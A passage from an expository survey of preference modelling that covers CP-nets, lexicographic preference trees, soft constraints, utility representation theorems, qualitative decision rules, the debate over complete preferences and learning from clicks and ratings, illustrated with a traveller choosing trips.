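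In *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets*, Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues (2014) proved that dominance queries are PSPACE-complete when networks may contain cycles. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory but possibly an enormous amount of time, and it includes all the NP-complete problems. The proof relies on a similarity to planning. A preference rule is like an action that a robot may take under certain conditions, and a sequence of improving flips is like a plan that leads from one state to another. Goldsmith and colleagues showed how to translate any problem in STRIPS, a standard planning language, into a dominance query. A fast method for answering these queries would therefore also be a fast method for planning in general, which nobody expects to exist. The result applies to networks written as compact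 rules, which can be exponentially shorter than full tables.

Many applications can do without dominance queries. A website that lists trips only has to avoid placing a worse trip above a better one. It can use an easier test, which Boutilier and colleagues call an *ordering query*, to check whether the rules permit one trip to be listed above another. The program looks at the attributes on which the two trips differ, ignoring any attribute that has a difference above it in the graph. If the first trip has the better value for at least one of the remaining attributes, it may go first. The cheap evening flight is better on price and the expensive morning train is better on transport, so either order is acceptable. For any acyclic network, this test takes time proportional to the number of attributes, and a program can use it to sort a whole list. The customer gets a sensible list but can't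 tell which rankings follow from her rules and which are arbitrary.

### Preferences that hold irrespective of other attributes

The traveller could close all six of her open pairs by saying that she prefers a cheap trip to an expensive one, whatever the transport and time. This is a much stronger statement than "cheap over expensive, all else being equal", because it ranks every cheap trip above every expensive one.

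Fargier and Mengin (2021), in *A Knowledge Compilation Map for Conditional Preference Statements-based Languages*, study a general language that contains both kinds of statement. Each statement has a condition, a preference between values of one or more attributes, and a possibly empty list of other attributes that may differ freely. All remaining attributes must be equal. Their example, adapted from work by Nic Wilson, is a person planning a holiday, who can leave now or wait until next month, go to one of three cities, and travel by plane or car. The person makes five statements:

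1. I would rather go now, irrespective of the city and the transport.
2. All else being equal, I prefer city 3 to city 1, and city 1 to city 2.
3. If I go now, I prefer to fly.
4. If I go now, I would rather fly to city 1 than drive to city 3.
5. If I go later, I prefer to drive, irrespective of the city.

There are 12 possible holidays, which make 66 pairs. The five statements decide 64 of them. If the person had stated every preference ceteris paribus and left out the fourth statement, the result would be an ordinary CP-net that decides 48. The fourth statement is needed because the second and third conflict when a flight to a less attractive city is compared with a drive to a better one. There are three such comparisons, and the fourth statement settles only the one it names. The other two are undecided because the statements don't rank flying to city 2 now against driving now to either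 of the other cities.

A *lexicographic preference tree*, or LP-tree, can represent the same preferences. As in a lexicographic order, the most important attribute is compared first, but the next attribute can depend on the values of the earlier ones. The root of the holiday tree is the departure date. If two holidays differ on it, the person prefers the earlier one. If both start next month, transport comes next, with the car preferred, and city comes after it. If both start now, the next node contains both city and transport, because the person weighs them against each other.

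To compare two alternatives, a program starts at the root and follows the branch that matches both until it reaches a node on which they differ. The table at that node determines which alternative is preferred. If the program finds no difference by the end of the branch, or if the table leaves the two values unranked, the alternatives are incomparable. The comparison is short because a branch never contains the same attribute twice.

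These trees can express many more rankings of the eight trips than plain lexicographic orders, which allow only 48. A tree with one attribute at each node has three possible roots and two ways to order the root's values. Each of its two branches has 16 possible arrangements of the remaining two attributes, which makes 3 × 2 × 16 × 16 = 1,536 different rankings. This is still less than 4 percent of the 40,320 possible rankings.

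### What the languages can express, and at what cost

Fargier and Mengin wanted a map of these languages because many questions about preference rules take too long to answer in some applications. Configurators, for example, which help customers put together a product such as a car, have to respond immediately. One remedy is to translate the rules in advance into another language that permits faster answers, even if the translation is much longer. To do this, a designer must know which languages can express the same preferences, how long the translation will be and which questions become easier.

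The general language can express any transitive preference relation, if necessary by listing the pairs one by one. Restricting the language makes some of these relations inexpressible. For example, a diner might rank meat with red wine first, then fish with white wine, then meat with white wine, and fish with red wine last. Rules that change one attribute at a time can place the two well-matched meals above the two badly matched ones. They can't rank the two matched meals against each other, because those differ in both dish and wine, and any further rule about dish or wine alone would contradict the diner's ranking. Each additional attribute that a rule may change at once makes more preference relations expressible, as does each additional attribute that an LP-tree may combine in one node.

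The same preference can take much longer to express in one notation than in another. A single statement using the word "irrespective" can put price above ten other two-valued attributes. Without that word, Fargier and Mengin's equivalent takes 3¹⁰ = 59,049 statements. CP-nets can also be long, because their tables need a row for every combination of parent values. Suppose a traveller prefers an early departure if ten conditions are all met, and a late one if any of them fails. Eleven short rules express this, but the corresponding table has 1,024 rows.

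The languages also differ in how fast a program can answer questions. In this table, "fast" means in polynomial time. The entry for trees and polytrees assumes two-valued attributes and a limited number of parents.

| Language | Is one alternative better than another? | Is there an alternative that beats all others? | Do the rules contradict each other? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CP-net, tree or polytree | Fast | Always, and fast to find | Never |
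| CP-net, acyclic | NP-hard | Always, and fast to find | Never |
| Single-attribute rules, cycles allowed | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| LP-tree | Fast | Fast | Fast |

Fargier and Mengin show that checking whether a given alternative is unbeaten is easy in all of these languages. The program only has to look for a single improving step, because without one there can be no sequence of them. They also explain why sorting remains easy for acyclic CP-nets even though comparing does not. Such a network is always consistent with at least one complete LP-tree, and a program can sort by that tree. For the traveller, it could use the tree that compares by price first, then transport, then time.

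An LP-tree with one attribute at each node is fast because it allows no trade-offs between attributes. If price comes first, saving one euro outweighs any improvement in the journey. Putting several attributes into one node allows compromises, but somebody then has to rank every combination of their values, which the compact notation was meant to avoid.

### Defaults and soft constraints

Two other families of methods, nonmonotonic logic and answer set programming, use declared preferences to choose among the sets of conclusions that rules allow. In *nonmonotonic logic*, a program draws conclusions that it may withdraw when it learns more. In the standard example, it concludes that Tweety the bird flies, then drops the conclusion on learning that Tweety is a penguin. One version uses *default rules* of the form "if A is known and B is consistent with everything else, conclude C". Applying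 as many defaults as possible without contradiction gives a set of conclusions called an *extension*, and there may be several. Suppose a company's defaults are that business trips go by train and that trips to early meetings go by plane. For a business trip to an early meeting, the traveller goes by train in one extension and by plane in another. If the company gives priority to the rule about meetings, only the extension with the plane remains. In answer set programming, a related approach, the solutions of a logic program are called answer sets, and preferences among rules or outcomes determine which are best.

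"Preferred" often has another meaning in this field, however. Pigozzi and colleagues describe Yoav Shoham's general scheme, which ranks possible states of the world and accepts whatever is true in all the top-ranked states that fit the evidence. The ranking usually reflects how normal each state is, so the preferred states are the ones a reasoner should expect, whether or not anyone wants them. The same mathematics can represent wishes or duties if one ranks the states by how good they are. A program that confuses the two meanings will treat a traveller's wish for the train to be on time as a reason to believe that it is.

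*Soft constraints*, the relaxed constraints mentioned earlier, come in several versions. In the weighted version, each violation carries a penalty, and the program looks for the option with the smallest total. The traveller might set a penalty of 2 for flying, 1 for travelling at the wrong time for the chosen transport, and 4 for an expensive ticket. The totals then run from 0 for the cheap morning train to 7 for the expensive morning flight, and they agree with her rules on all 22 pairs that the rules decide. They also decide the six pairs that the rules leave open, always in favour of the cheap trip. If the penalty for an expensive ticket were 0.5, the totals would still agree with her rules but would favour the expensive trip in all six open pairs.

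The fuzzy version rates each trip only by its most serious violation. If that violation is a high price, all four expensive trips are equally bad, even though the traveller prefers some to others. A lexicographic version breaks such ties by comparing less serious violations. Nunes, Miles and colleagues explain in *An introduction to reasoning over qualitative multi-attribute preferences* that a single algebraic framework covers all these versions. It needs a set of possible degrees of satisfaction, one operation that combines them and another that picks the better one.

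Researchers have translated acyclic CP-nets into soft constraints to make comparisons fast. The translation preserves the order of every pair of options that the original rules decide, and either ranks the other pairs or treats them as ties. That is reasonable for a shop that only wants to sort its products, but the program should not present the result as the customer's own preferences. Soft constraints suit problems such as scheduling meetings, where some conflicts are unavoidable. However, finding the best solution is NP-hard, and most versions require a number for each constraint, which many people will find harder to supply than a rule.

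### Where written rules go wrong

Rules that sound reasonable one at a time can contradict each other. Goldsmith and colleagues give an example with two attributes, adapted here to trips. Suppose a traveller going by train prefers the morning to the evening, and a traveller going by plane prefers the evening to the morning. Suppose the same traveller also prefers the plane to the train for a morning trip, and the train to the plane for an evening trip. The evening train is then better than the evening flight, which is better than the morning flight, which is better than the morning train, which is better than the evening train, so every trip is better than itself. With two attributes, the contradiction is easy to find by drawing the four trips on paper. In a large network, detecting such contradictions is PSPACE-complete, like answering a dominance query.

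A tool could avoid the problem by forbidding cycles of arrows, but some cycles are harmless. A diner may prefer red wine with meat and white wine with fish, and also prefer meat with red wine and fish with white. Each attribute then depends on the other, but the preferences are consistent, and no acyclic network can express them. Goldsmith and colleagues therefore argue that acyclic networks are too limited even for some simple decisions. Boutilier and colleagues reply in effect that cyclic networks are rarely natural, since the attributes in a cycle must all be equally important, and that such attributes can often be merged into one. Merging the diner's two attributes into one for the whole meal removes the cycle, but the table must then rank all four meals, so the diner has to say whether meat with red wine is better than fish with white.

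The ceteris paribus reading can also be too strict. Boutilier and colleagues quote the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who told his wife, while they were choosing a table for their living room, that a round one was better than a square one. He meant that a round table was better than a square one that did not differ *significantly* in height, wood, price and so on. A CP-net requires the other attributes to be exactly equal, so his remark would no longer apply if the round table cost five euros more. Reading it as "irrespective of everything else" would be too broad, since he would then have to prefer even an ugly round table at ten times the price.

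Statements of indifference are even riskier. Suppose the traveller doesn't mind whether she takes the train or the plane, but prefers the morning if she takes the train and the evening if she flies. These preferences are contradictory under the ceteris paribus reading, which treats the train and the plane as equally good at any given hour. The morning train is then better than the evening train, which is as good as the evening flight, which is better than the morning flight, which is as good as the morning train. She probably meant that a morning train and an evening flight are equally good.

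Missing trade-offs are the most common problem, and they get worse as the number of attributes grows. With ten independent two-valued attributes, the rules rank only 58,025 of the 523,776 pairs, about 11 percent. Nunes and colleagues add that users rarely state trade-offs in advance, because they work them out only when facing a concrete choice.

An extension called the TCP-net lets people declare that one attribute is more important than another. If two alternatives differ only in those two attributes, the one with the better value for the more important attribute is preferred. Such declarations can have larger effects than people expect. If the traveller adds that price is more important than time, she settles two of her six open pairs. If she adds instead that price is more important than transport, the cheap morning flight, which is the worst of the cheap trips, beats the expensive morning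 train, which is the best of the expensive ones. Every cheap trip therefore beats every expensive one, which settles all six pairs.

In 2015, Nunes and colleagues found few real applications of qualitative preference reasoning and knew of none in industry. The difficulty with trade-offs may be part of the reason. CP-nets also require a fixed list of values for each attribute, so they cannot directly express that a lower price is always better. A traveller can say in one sentence that she would pay up to 30 euros more for a morning train, but not 100. To write this as rules, she would have to divide prices into bands and compare the bands one by one. Numerical weights express this trade-off much more easily.

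## Representing preferences by a utility function

Numerical weights can represent only some preferences. Economists and mathematicians have worked out which ones by proving *representation theorems*, each of which states that every preference relation meeting certain conditions has a utility function of a particular kind.

### Finite and infinite sets of alternatives

For finitely many alternatives, completeness and transitivity are sufficient for a utility function to exist. One such function scores each alternative by the number of alternatives it is at least as good as, including itself. If x is better than y, then by transitivity x is at least as good as everything y is at least as good as. The score of x also includes x itself, which the score of y does not, so x scores higher. Equally good alternatives get equal scores. In a ranking of the eight trips without ties, the worst trip scores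 1 and the best scores 8.

Counting doesn't work for infinite sets, and in 1954 the economist Gérard Debreu showed that some preferences over them have no utility function at all. His counterexample is a lexicographic order on pairs of real numbers. An example is a traveller who always prefers the cheaper trip and chooses the shorter one only if the prices are exactly equal, where a price can be any real number. If a utility function existed, then at each price a one-hour trip would have a higher utility than a two-hour trip, leaving a gap between the two utilities. The gaps for different prices couldn't overlap, because both trips at the lower price are better than both trips at the higher one. Every gap would contain at least one fraction, so each price would have a fraction of its own. This is impossible because there are more real numbers than fractions, as Georg Cantor proved in the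 nineteenth century. So no utility function represents the traveller's preferences, even though they are complete and transitive.

The difficulty disappears when there are finitely many values. The weights of 4, 2 and 1 in the traveller's first points system reproduced a lexicographic order because each was larger than the sum of the later ones. Finer scales need more extreme weights. If prices come in whole cents and no journey takes longer than a day, saving one cent must count for more than saving 24 hours. If prices can differ by a tenth of a cent, even saving that tenth must count for more. As the steps shrink towards zero, no finite weight on price stays large enough.

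Debreu also proved that complete and transitive preferences over such pairs do have a utility function if they are *continuous*, meaning that a small enough change to two trips never reverses a strict preference between them. The lexicographic traveller violates this condition because she prefers a one-hour trip to a two-hour trip at the same price, but prefers the two-hour trip if the one-hour trip costs more by any amount. Real tickets are priced in cents, so a designer will never encounter this exact problem.

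### Risk and cardinal utility

An ordinal utility function is enough for choosing a trip as long as the traveller knows what she will get. Suppose she can buy either an ordinary ticket for her middle-ranked trip or a standby ticket that gives her an even chance of her best trip or her worst. The standard method compares *expected utilities*, which are averages weighted by probability. If her utilities for the best, middle and worst trips are 3, 2 and 0, the standby ticket has an expected utility of 1.5 and the ordinary ticket has 2, so she should buy the ordinary ticket. Squaring the utilities gives 9, 4 and 0, which rank the trips in the same order. But the standby ticket now has an expected utility of 4.5 and the ordinary ticket has 4, so she should buy the standby ticket. Her ranking of the trips therefore isn't enough to determine which ticket she should buy.

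Von Neumann and Morgenstern found conditions under which choices between such gambles do determine the missing information. A *lottery* in their sense is a set of outcomes with a probability for each. Textbooks usually state four axioms about a person's preferences among lotteries. The first two are the familiar ones, completeness and transitivity. The other two are:

- **Continuity.** If L is better than M, and M is better than N, then some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M.
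- **Independence.** L is at least as good as M exactly when a mixture of L with any third lottery is at least as good as the same mixture with M in place of L.

The theorem is that preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if utilities can be assigned to outcomes so that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The utilities are unique apart from the choice of zero and unit, like temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Multiplying them all by a positive number and adding a constant preserves the preferences they represent, but squaring them would change those preferences.

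The proof also shows how to measure utilities. If the best trip has utility 1 and the worst has utility 0, the utility of the middle trip is the chance of the best trip at which the traveller is indifferent between the standby ticket and the middle trip. Continuity guarantees that such a chance exists. With original utilities of 3, 2 and 0, it is two-thirds. With 9, 4 and 0, it is four-ninths, so the traveller prefers a standby ticket with an even chance of the best trip to the middle trip. Independence then lets us replace each outcome in a complicated lottery with an equivalent gamble between the best trip and the worst. Every lottery therefore reduces to a single chance of the best trip, and the traveller prefers the lottery with the higher chance.

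These numbers reflect both how much a traveller values each trip and her attitude to risk. She may insist on a two-thirds chance of the best trip because she finds the middle trip nearly as good, or because she dislikes gambling, and her choices between lotteries don't show which. Pigozzi and colleagues point to another kind of cardinal information, which can be collected without lotteries by asking whether the improvement from one trip to a second is at least as large as the improvement from a third to a fourth.

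An ordinal utility function can still rank some lotteries. Cailloux and Destercke (2017), in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, give an example with three outcomes. The first lottery has chances of 50, 30 and 20 percent for the best, middle and worst outcome, and the second has chances of 60, 30 and 10 percent. The second is better under any utilities that respect the order of the outcomes, because it has a higher chance of the best outcome and a lower chance of the worst. This relation is called *stochastic dominance*. A third lottery, with a 70 percent chance of the best outcome and a 30 percent chance of the worst, is incomparable with both because it has the highest chance of the best outcome but also the highest chance of the worst.

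### Additive and generalized additive utility

The theorem guarantees a utility for every outcome but gives no formula for it. To avoid listing the utilities one by one, designers usually assume an *additive* utility function, which has one term for each attribute:

u(x) = u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₂) + … + uₙ(xₙ)

A weighted sum, with its fixed exchange rates, is the special case in which every term is linear. In the general form, the value of an hour can change. However, the terms must be cardinal. Hüllermeier and Słowiński warn that adding numbers from an ordinal scale is meaningless. If a comfort rating from 1 to 5 only ranks the seats, adding it to a punctuality rating gives a total that depends on an arbitrary choice of labels.

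A weighted sum also can't represent a preference for balance. Suppose one hotel scores 10 for quiet and 0 for location, a second scores 0 and 10, and a third scores 4 on both. If the weights add up to 1, the third hotel's total is 4, but at least one of the others always totals 5 or more, so the balanced hotel never wins. It can win under an additive function with diminishing returns, such as the sum of the square roots of the scores. Viappiani, in *Preference Modeling and Preference Elicitation*, describes another solution, the ordered weighted average, which applies its weights to an alternative's lowest score, second-lowest score and so on, whichever attributes they belong to.

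In an additive utility function, attributes do not interact, so the expected utility of a lottery depends only on the probabilities of each attribute's values, not on how the values are combined. Suppose one lottery gives the traveller an even chance of a morning train or an evening flight, and another gives her an even chance of an evening train or a morning flight. Both give her a 50 percent chance of a train and a 50 percent chance of a morning departure. If her utility were additive in transport and time, she would be indifferent between the lotteries. But she should prefer the first, because the time suits the transport in both outcomes. An additive function of her three attributes cannot even reproduce her ranking of the trips, since it would have to add the same amount for a morning departure by train as by plane.

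A *generalized additive* utility function has terms for groups of attributes, and the groups may overlap. It assumes that two lotteries have the same expected utility if they give the same probabilities to every combination of values within each group (Boutilier, Bacchus and Brafman, 2013, *UCP-Networks*). For the traveller, one group is price alone and the other is transport and time together. The two lotteries above differ in their combinations of transport and time, so the function can rank one above the other.

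How many numbers are needed depends on how many attributes interact. If ten two-valued attributes form a row and each interacts only with its neighbours, nine tables of four numbers are enough, or 36 numbers in total. A single group containing all ten attributes can represent any utility function, but its table needs 1,024 numbers, one for each alternative. Overlapping groups also make it harder to find the best alternative, because changing an attribute to improve one term may worsen another.

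### What the traveller's rules require of the weights

The traveller's four rules fit a generalized additive function with only three weights. Let p be the weight for a low price, t the weight for going by train, and s the weight for leaving at a time that suits the mode of transport. The utility of a trip is the sum of the weights that apply to it:

u(trip) = p (if cheap) + t (if by train) + s (if the time suits the transport)

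Apart from the price, the morning train is worth t + s, the evening train t, the evening flight s and the morning flight 0.

Each rule compares trips that agree on everything except one attribute, so it becomes an inequality between two such sums. Preferring a cheap trip to an expensive one requires p > 0. Preferring the morning for a train and the evening for a flight requires s > 0 in both cases. "Train over plane" has to hold at both times of day. In the morning, the train has the suitable time and the flight does not, so the rule requires t + s > 0. In the evening it is the other way round, and the rule requires t > s. The four rules together therefore mean:

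p > 0 and t > s > 0

Any weights that satisfy these inequalities agree with all the traveller's rules and with all 22 pairs that the rules decide. The penalties of 4, 2 and 1 in the earlier example of soft constraints were one such choice. The rules place no upper limit on p and no lower limit except zero, which is why they leave open the six pairs in which a lower price stands against a better journey. The formula does settle them, once the weights are known:

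| Cheap trip | Expensive trip | The cheap trip is better if |
|---|---|---|
| Evening train | Morning train | p > s |
| Morning flight | Evening flight | p > s |
| Evening flight | Evening train | p > t − s |
| Evening flight | Morning train | p > t |
| Morning flight | Evening train | p > t |
| Morning flight | Morning train | p > t + s |

The first two pairs depend on the same condition, so the formula can't rank the cheap trip higher in one and the expensive trip higher in the other. The traveller never made that assumption. She may gladly pay for a morning train, because she can work on it, but care much less about the time of a flight. The three weights can produce only six of the 14 complete rankings without ties that obey her rules. If each of the four journeys has its own value, the function can produce all 14, but she has to provide one more number.

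UCP-networks generalise the inequality t > s. They are CP-nets in which each table contains utilities instead of rankings, and the utility of an alternative is the sum of one entry from each table. Boutilier and colleagues prove that such a sum respects the ceteris paribus rules exactly when every attribute *dominates its children*. An attribute does so if giving it a worse value loses at least as much utility as the attributes that depend on it could together gain from the change. For transport and time, the condition is t ≥ s, or t > s if the traveller strictly prefers the train.

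This is much weaker than requiring a lexicographic order. Suppose ten two-valued attributes form a chain in which each depends on the one before. Weights of 10, 9, 8 and so on down to 1 satisfy the rules, whereas a lexicographic order needs weights like 512, 256, 128 and so on down to 1. With the smaller weights, several violations further down the chain can outweigh one near the top.

Adding utilities also removes the main computational difficulty of CP-nets, because a program can compare two alternatives by computing two sums instead of searching for a sequence of flips. It can still find the best alternative by choosing values from the top of the graph downwards. But UCP-networks still cannot contain cycles. An example from the same paper, applied to the diner, has utilities of 9 for meat with red wine, 8 for fish with white, 2 for fish with red and 1 for meat with white. No UCP-network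 can represent these utilities with dish and wine as separate attributes, but a generalized additive function can, with a single table.

### Choosing under uncertainty without numbers

Calculating expected utility requires probabilities as well as utilities, and a person may be unable to supply either. *Qualitative decision theory* studies how to choose under uncertainty using only orderings, such as "rain is more likely than snow" and "arriving late is worse than paying more".

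The usual framework for decision-making under uncertainty comes from the statistician Leonard Savage. An *act* is something a person can do, and its consequence depends on the *state* of the world. Savage started from preferences among acts and gave axioms from which both probabilities and utilities follow. *Decision-Making under Ordinal Preferences and Comparative Uncertainty* (Dubois, Fargier and Prade, 2013) goes in the opposite direction, deriving a ranking of acts from an ordering of events by likelihood and an ordering of consequences by preference.

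The obvious rule, which they call *lifting*, is to prefer the act that is more likely to turn out better. It resembles majority voting, with states in the place of voters, and it has the same defect. Suppose a traveller can take three routes, and three traffic patterns are equally likely:

| | Pattern A | Pattern B | Pattern C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route 1 | early | on time | late |
| Route 2 | on time | late | early |
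| Route 3 | late | early | on time |

Route 1 beats route 2 under patterns A and B, route 2 beats route 3 under A and C, and route 3 beats route 1 under B and C, so the rule produces a cycle. But the routes have equal expected utility, because all three have the same chances of being early, on time and late.

Dubois and his co-authors therefore kept the lifting rule and most of Savage's axioms, and required strict preferences among acts to be transitive. They found that the ordering of events then had to come from *possibility theory* rather than from probabilities. In possibility theory, an event is only as plausible as the most plausible state in it, so small risks never add up. Suppose a punctual flight is more plausible than fog, a strike or a breakdown taken singly. It is then also more plausible than the three taken together. With probabilities of 28 percent for a punctual flight and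 24 percent for each mishap, by contrast, a delay would be far more likely, at 72 percent.

Savage gives the example of a cook who has broken five good eggs into a bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth that may be rotten. The numbers rank the six possible consequences, with 6 for the best.

| | The egg is fresh | The egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | six-egg omelette (6) | nothing to eat (1) |
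| Break it into a cup first | six-egg omelette, a cup to wash (5) | five-egg omelette, a cup to wash (3) |
| Throw it away | five-egg omelette, a good egg wasted (2) | five-egg omelette (4) |

If the cook thinks the egg is more likely fresh than rotten, the rule recommends breaking it into the bowl. If she thinks it is more likely rotten, the rule recommends throwing it away, and if she finds the two equally likely, all three acts are equally good. The rule never ranks the cup above both other acts, although most cooks would use the cup if they had any doubt. If we treat the six ranks as utilities for illustration, the cup has the highest expected utility when the chance of a fresh egg is between 25 and 67 percent.

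Dubois and colleagues conclude that the approach leads to reckless decisions if the person can rank all states by plausibility, because she always acts as if the most plausible state were the real one. If she can rank only some of them, most acts remain incomparable, so the approach leads to hardly any decisions.

Fargier and Perny (2013) show in *Qualitative Models for Decision Under Uncertainty without the Commensurability Assumption* that a more sophisticated ordinal rule will not help. They assume that the preference between two acts depends only on which act has the better consequence in each state, not on how much better. Under mild further conditions, every such preference follows a lifting rule. With Dubois and Prade, they find the same limits in *Qualitative decision theory* and describe the difficulties as perfectly analogous to those in voting theory.

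One solution is to place likelihood and preference on a common scale, still without probabilities. A pessimistic rule of this kind excludes bad consequences that are sufficiently implausible and evaluates each act by the worst of the rest. For an egg that is as likely to be fresh as rotten, the worst consequences of the acts have ranks 1, 3 and 2, so the rule selects the cup. Dubois, Prade and Sabbadin (2013), in *Qualitative Decision Theory with Sugeno Integrals*, give axioms for a wider family of such rules, in which a kind of median replaces the average.

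The common scale requires information that the two separate orderings do not contain. In an example from Fargier and Perny, moving all the consequences up the common scale past the plausibility of one state changes the recommended act, even though the order of the consequences stays the same. The person would have to answer questions like "is it worse to go hungry than it is surprising to find a rotten egg?", which do not seem any easier than estimating a probability. Rules based only on the worst case are also coarse, like the fuzzy version of soft constraints. In *Qualitative decision rules under uncertainty*, Dubois and Fargier list the approach's three main defects as coarseness, indecision and excessive boldness. Rough numbers are probably better for most decisions that involve risk.

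### The dispute over completeness

Von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed completeness but, as Cailloux and Destercke note, called it "very dubious" as an idealisation of reality. In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962), the economist Robert Aumann wrote that completeness was perhaps the most questionable axiom of utility theory, and he doubted it even as a standard of rationality.

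In Aumann's theory, if someone prefers x to y, then x has the higher utility, but a higher utility doesn't imply a preference. The traveller's weights of 4, 2 and 1 define a utility function in this sense because they agree with every preference she declared. They also rank six pairs that she left open. Two years later, Aumann published a correction because one of his theorems was false as stated. The theorem holds if finitely many linear functions define the preferences, or under a stronger version of the continuity axiom.

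Unlike a one-way function, a set of utility functions shows which rankings are real preferences. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok's *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* keeps the other von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and proves, under a technical condition on the outcomes, that there is a set of utility functions for which one lottery is at least as good as another exactly when every function in the set gives it at least as high an expected utility. For the traveller's eight trips, two functions are enough, one with weights of 4, 2 and 1 and the other with weights of 0.5, 2 and 1. They agree on the 22 pairs that she can rank by her rules and disagree on the other six. *Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences* (2015) describes similar work by Truman Bewley, Teddy Seidenfeld and others for cases where probabilities must also be derived from preferences.

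Such a set can be understood in two ways, which Cailloux and Destercke describe as absence of knowledge and knowledge of absence. The traveller may have definite weights that nobody has found yet, in which case an open comparison reflects missing information. Or her values may not determine how much money a better journey is worth, in which case there is nothing to find.

They argue that people's preferences have real gaps. On their definition, a person prefers one thing to another only if the attraction remains when irrelevant details change. They cite a 1988 study by Amos Tversky and colleagues about a polluted beach. One programme would clean it up completely for $750,000 a year, and another would clean it up partly for $250,000. Of 104 people who chose between the programmes, 48 percent preferred the complete clean-up. Another 170 people instead named the cost at which one programme would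 be as good as the other, and only 12 percent of their answers favoured the complete clean-up. The difference is systematic, as in the betting experiments.

This is good evidence that many people had no firm exchange rate between money and pollution. Whether it shows that their preferences were incomplete depends on the definition. An economist who studies only choices can say that each person's choices were complete and treat the prices as something else. Cailloux and Destercke accept that completeness may be justified within such a narrow frame, but they doubt that the frame suits a recommender system, which should serve its users however it asks its questions.

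The main argument for completeness as a standard of rationality is similar to the one about the stamp collector. Suppose a traveller has an expensive ticket for a morning train and can't rank it against a cheap ticket for the evening train. She swaps it for the evening ticket, since she prefers neither. She then swaps the evening ticket for another morning ticket that costs a euro more than her first, because she can't rank those two either. She has lost a euro without ever acting against her preferences. The usual reply is that she can avoid the loss by remembering her first ticket and refusing any ticket that is worse. This rule protects her without requiring her to decide how much a morning train is worth, but it makes her choices depend on what she has owned before.

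Risk creates a more serious problem for people who think the gaps in preferences are real. Suppose someone has no exchange rate between apples and oranges, and her options are one apple plus one orange for certain or a coin toss that gives her three apples or three oranges. The toss yields one and a half of each on average, so it has the higher expected utility at every exchange rate, and a set of utility functions therefore favours it. Yet she would not prefer either three apples or three oranges to the mixed pair. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proposes that one lottery can be better than another only if some outcome of the first is better than some outcome of the second. It proves that this principle conflicts with the independence axiom whenever preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of alternatives.

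If the gap is only missing information, the puzzle disappears, because at least one of the two results is better than the mixed pair whatever her true exchange rate is, and we just don't know which. Someone who believes the gap is real must give up either the principle or independence, and the usual argument for expected utility requires independence.

Decision aiding has methods for both interpretations. In a simplified version of ELECTRE III, one alternative is at least as good as another if it does at least as well on most criteria and isn't far behind on any. If one trip is slightly better on two criteria and much worse on the third, neither is at least as good as the other, so the method leaves them incomparable even when it has all the information it requires. Robust methods instead keep every utility function that fits the decision maker's answers and report a preference only if it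 holds under all of them. Further answers can rule out functions until only one ranking is left.

When a program that advises people doesn't know which of two options a person prefers, it may lack information, or the person may have no ranking of the two. Another question may supply missing information, but it may only force an arbitrary answer if the person has no ranking. The distinction also affects what the program can infer. Suppose a traveller is choosing among three trips, and the program knows that she prefers neither of the first two to the third. If she has a complete ranking without ties, the third trip must be her favourite. If her preferences have real gaps, the program can conclude only that she prefers no other trip to it.

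Viappiani accepts, as do Cailloux and Destercke, that incomparability can have either source, so a designer would like to observe it directly. Eric Danan and Anthony Ziegelmeyer suggested looking for people who will pay a small amount to postpone a choice. Some airlines sell this option, holding a fare for a few days for a fee. But a traveller who pays the fee may already know which flight she prefers and be waiting to hear whether her meeting will take place.

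## Collecting explicit and implicit feedback

A program has to observe a traveller to find out which utility functions fit her. It can request *explicit feedback*, meaning judgements she gives when asked, or record *implicit feedback*, such as clicks and purchases, from which it infers her preferences. Recording her behaviour takes almost no effort and saves her the time of answering questions, but she didn't click to express her preferences, so somebody has to decide what each click means.

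### Six kinds of feedback

| Feedback | Cost to the person | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | A few seconds per item | Roughly how much she likes one item | The order of items with equal ratings |
| Pairwise comparison | A few seconds per pair | Which of two items is better | How much better, and whether either is any good |
| Ranking | Rises steeply with the length of the list | The order of every pair on the list | The same as for a comparison |
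| Click | None | Which item looked promising among those she saw | Whether the item was worth opening |
| Purchase | None beyond the price | What she chose over other things she could afford | Whether she was glad of it afterwards |
| Free text | A few minutes, once | Conditions, exceptions and reasons | Exact trade-offs |

If the traveller gives each of the eight trips between one and five stars, at least three pairs must tie. Each comparison orders one pair, and 16 well-chosen comparisons are enough for a complete ranking if her answers are transitive. She could also write the ranking herself, but few people would rank eighty trips carefully. Unlike comparisons, ratings can show that she dislikes every trip, because she can easily pick the better of two trips she would never take.

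People can say a lot about their preferences in one sentence of free text. *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a student who needs one of two courses for her degree but doesn't want to take both because they overlap. It would take many comparisons between timetables to discover this. The drawback of free text is that a person or program has to interpret it.

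### What clicks on search results show

Very few people volunteer ratings of search results. Joachims argued in *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data* (2002) that search engines didn't need them because their logs already contained enough information, at almost no cost.

Users apparently click on the most promising links they see, however good or bad the list is, so a click can't simply be taken to mean that the page was relevant. Joachims cites data on three ranking methods tried on a search engine at Carnegie Mellon University. People judged the methods to be of clearly different quality, yet the average position of the clicked links was between 6.0 and 6.3 for all three.

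Joachims therefore treated clicks as comparisons. Suppose a user clicks on results 1, 3 and 7 in a list of ten. If she read from the top, she saw result 2 before she clicked on result 3 and decided to skip it. The rule is that a clicked link is preferred to every unclicked link above it, which gives five pairs:

- 3 ≻ 2
- 7 ≻ 2
- 7 ≻ 4
- 7 ≻ 5
- 7 ≻ 6

The click on result 1 produces no preference because there is no link above it. The rule doesn't rank the three clicked links against each other, and it produces no preferences involving results 8 to 10, which the user may never have seen. This leaves 40 of the 45 possible pairs unranked.

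All five pairs contradict the order on the screen. The search engine learns only from cases where the user passed over a higher link, so its own influence on her can't be counted as her approval. But reversing the whole list would agree with every pair the rule ever produces, so a designer has to make sure that the program learns from the content of the pages and not from their positions.

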